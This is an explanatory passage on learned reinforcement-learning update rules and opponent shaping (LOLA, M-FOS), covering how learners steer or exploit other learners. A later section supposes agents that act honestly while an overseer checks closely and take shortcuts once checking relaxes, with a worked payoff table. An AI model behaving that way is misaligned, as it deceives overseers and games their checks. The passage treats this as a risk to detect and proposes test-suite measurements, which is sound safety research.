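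Luo and Li report an entropy of 8.485 for the nearly uniform prediction in Disco103's agents and attribute it to the constantly changing partner. But they say the prediction has 600 possible values, and the highest possible entropy for 600 values is $\ln 600 \approx 6.4$. An entropy of 8.485 would require more than 4,800 values, so either the description or the calculation must be wrong. Measuring the same prediction in an agent that trains alone would show whether the partner affects its entropy. Their evidence that this prediction stabilizes training doesn't depend on the 8.485 figure.

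Luo and Li also tried to adapt Disco103 to teammates by continuing its outer loop. In Overcooked, the best of the adapted versions improved agents' scores with unfamiliar partners by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.38 for the original rule in the same setup. A longer search produced 48 more rules, but Luo and Li report only how far the rules' weights moved, not how well the rules train agents.

### Rules that steer other learners

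Disco103's outer loop used environments with a single learner, so it did not select for rules that account for how an agent's behavior changes what another agent learns. Some other rules do this explicitly, which researchers call opponent shaping even if the other agent is a partner.

The best-known example is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, wrote by hand. Call the two players' parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and their expected returns $V_1$ and $V_2$. An ordinary learner improves $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA player instead improves its return after the other player's next update:

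$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \beta\, \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial \theta_2},$$

where $\beta$ is the other player's step size. Because $V_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the LOLA player can change the direction in which the other player learns.

Suppose $\theta_1$ is how generously player 1 rewards help and $\theta_2$ is how much player 2 helps, with returns $V_1 = \theta_2 - \theta_1$ and $V_2 = \theta_1\theta_2$. If player 1 is an ordinary learner, it treats $\theta_2$ as fixed, so the slope of its return in $\theta_1$ is −1 and it lowers $\theta_1$. If player 1 uses LOLA, it also accounts for player 2's next update, which raises $\theta_2$ by $\beta\theta_1$, so its return is $\theta_2 + (\beta - 1)\theta_1$. When $\beta = 2$, the slope is +1 and the LOLA player raises $\theta_1$, because rewarding help more generously leads player 2 to help more.

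In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, steering another learner can benefit both sides. Two ordinary learners usually end up defecting, while two LOLA players, which try to steer each other's learning, learn tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) treats this as evidence that self-interested agents can reach the best joint outcome with the right learning rule. Foerster and colleagues warned that agents that fail to develop such reciprocity could cause disastrous outcomes in human society.

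LOLA has serious limits, though. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), it has to know the other player's learning rule, relies on noisy derivatives and considers only immediate effects. It also assumes that the other player isn't trying to shape its learning in turn, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant." *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to players who push ahead and expect the other to comply. In the game of chicken, for example, where two drivers who both refuse to swerve lose 100 points each, two LOLA players averaged −85.96.

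### Learning to exploit a learner

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) introduces M-FOS, a system that learns to steer other learners. M-FOS treats another player's whole training run as one long game. After each episode, the other player updates its policy as usual, and M-FOS chooses its own next policy. In simple games, a neural network makes this choice from both players' last policies, so the network is a learned update rule. The outer loop scores the network by its total return over 100 episodes, without access to the other player's learning algorithm.

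In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used to test M-FOS, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. M-FOS scored −0.51 against an ordinary learner, which scored −2.14, less than it would have scored if both had always defected. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a strategy that rewarded cooperation just enough to sustain it. The learner improved its policy a little after each episode but never caught up. In a coin-collecting game, M-FOS scored 44.26 and a PPO learner scored −24.62.

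Two M-FOS players learned to cooperate with each other, scoring −1.01 each. Lee and colleagues' learned rule also cooperated with copies of itself and exploited simpler learners.

The search method also affected whether the learned rule cooperated. Lu and colleagues trained one version of M-FOS with PPO, and it cooperated with LOLA, with both players scoring about −1. The version they found with a genetic algorithm exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. The game and the meta-objective were the same in both cases, so a developer could not have predicted from them alone whether the rule would exploit its partner.

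### When the other learner is a person or an overseer

None of these experiments involved people, but the method doesn't require the other learner to be a program. Lu and colleagues suggest that M-FOS could shape recommendation systems, trading models and any system trained on real-world data. A person who supervises an agent also learns, using the results of earlier checks to decide how closely to check it.

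Suppose honest work earns an agent 1 point per task. A shortcut earns 2 points if the overseer doesn't check the task and 0 if the overseer does. In the first week, the overseer checks 40% of tasks, so shortcuts earn 1.2 points on average. In the second week, the overseer checks 10% of tasks if the first week's checks found no shortcuts, and 60% if they found any.

| First week | Second week | Average points per task, both weeks added |
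|---|---|---|
| shortcuts, 1.2 | honest, 1.0 | 2.2 |
| honest, 1.0 | honest, 1.0 | 2.0 |
| honest, 1.0 | shortcuts, 1.8 | 2.8 |

An agent that considered only the current week would take shortcuts immediately, and the overseer would catch it. An outer loop that scored both weeks would favor a rule that trains agents to be honest until the overseer relaxes. During the first week, such an agent's work would be indistinguishable from an honest agent's.

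The discovery of existing rules such as LPG and DiscoRL involved no overseer, so it did not select for influencing one. The danger would increase if developers ran an outer loop among simulated users or overseers and scored only the agents' returns. Even then, the resulting rule might not work on people. M-FOS learned to exploit each opponent by training against that same kind of opponent, and real overseers vary more and can change their methods. However, a rule that trained agents for many customers would encounter many similar overseers, and an outer loop that kept running could learn from all of them. The rule might also steer some people into helping it do better work, as LOLA players steer each other into cooperation, and developers could not distinguish this from exploiting them by looking at returns alone.

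### What a test suite should measure

A test suite for a learned rule has to train new agents with it and measure more than their return:

| Measurement | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks completed | high return without doing the task |
| Results with each type of unfamiliar partner, before and after training | progress that depends on one partner |
| Behavior at many points in training, past the longest discovery lifetime | failures that appear late |
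| Updates needed to follow a reversed reward | a goal stored in the rule |
| Changes in a simulated overseer's checking | influence over the overseer |
| Worst results across random seeds | occasional bad agents hidden by the average |

The suite should also include tests for particular incentives, such as a prisoner's dilemma played against the agent's past self. Some environments should come from a search for ones where the rule does badly. GROOVE's regret measure can be used to find these for a finished rule. Jackson and colleagues trained LPG, then ranked 10,000 new levels by how far LPG fell behind A2C.

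Developers could borrow a method from Luo and Li to test whether an agent influences its overseer. Luo and Li slightly changed an agent's action probabilities, let its partner learn from the results, and then measured the effect on the agent's own later learning. In a comparison run, they restored the partner's old parameters before the agent resumed learning, so the difference between the two runs had to come from what the partner had learned. The same comparison with a simulated overseer as the partner would show how much an agent's behavior affects its own training by changing the overseer.

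This measurement cannot replace long tests. Luo and Li found that taking it at about 66,000 steps did not improve on ordinary early scores for predicting performance with unfamiliar partners at 1.05 million steps. That may be partly because the measurement was noisy, since repeated measurements agreed poorly in three of four cases.

### How much a passed suite shows

If a developer trains 300 agents and none of them fails, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of 1%, 300 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. But this estimate applies only to agents, environments and lifetimes like those in the test. All 300 agents use the same learned update rule, so if the rule fails under a condition the test leaves out, it could fail for all of them.

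A test suite also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose a rule. If each bad rule has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 bad rules passes is 92%. Using the suite this way makes it part of the meta-objective, so developers need separate tests that have no influence on the search.

Results for one kind of agent may not hold for another. Disco103 did poorly with Gaspard's small agents and short training runs, and Goldie and colleagues found that the best form of a rule varied with the environment. If Disco103 passed a test suite with small game-playing agents, that would be weak evidence about how it would behave when training a language model.
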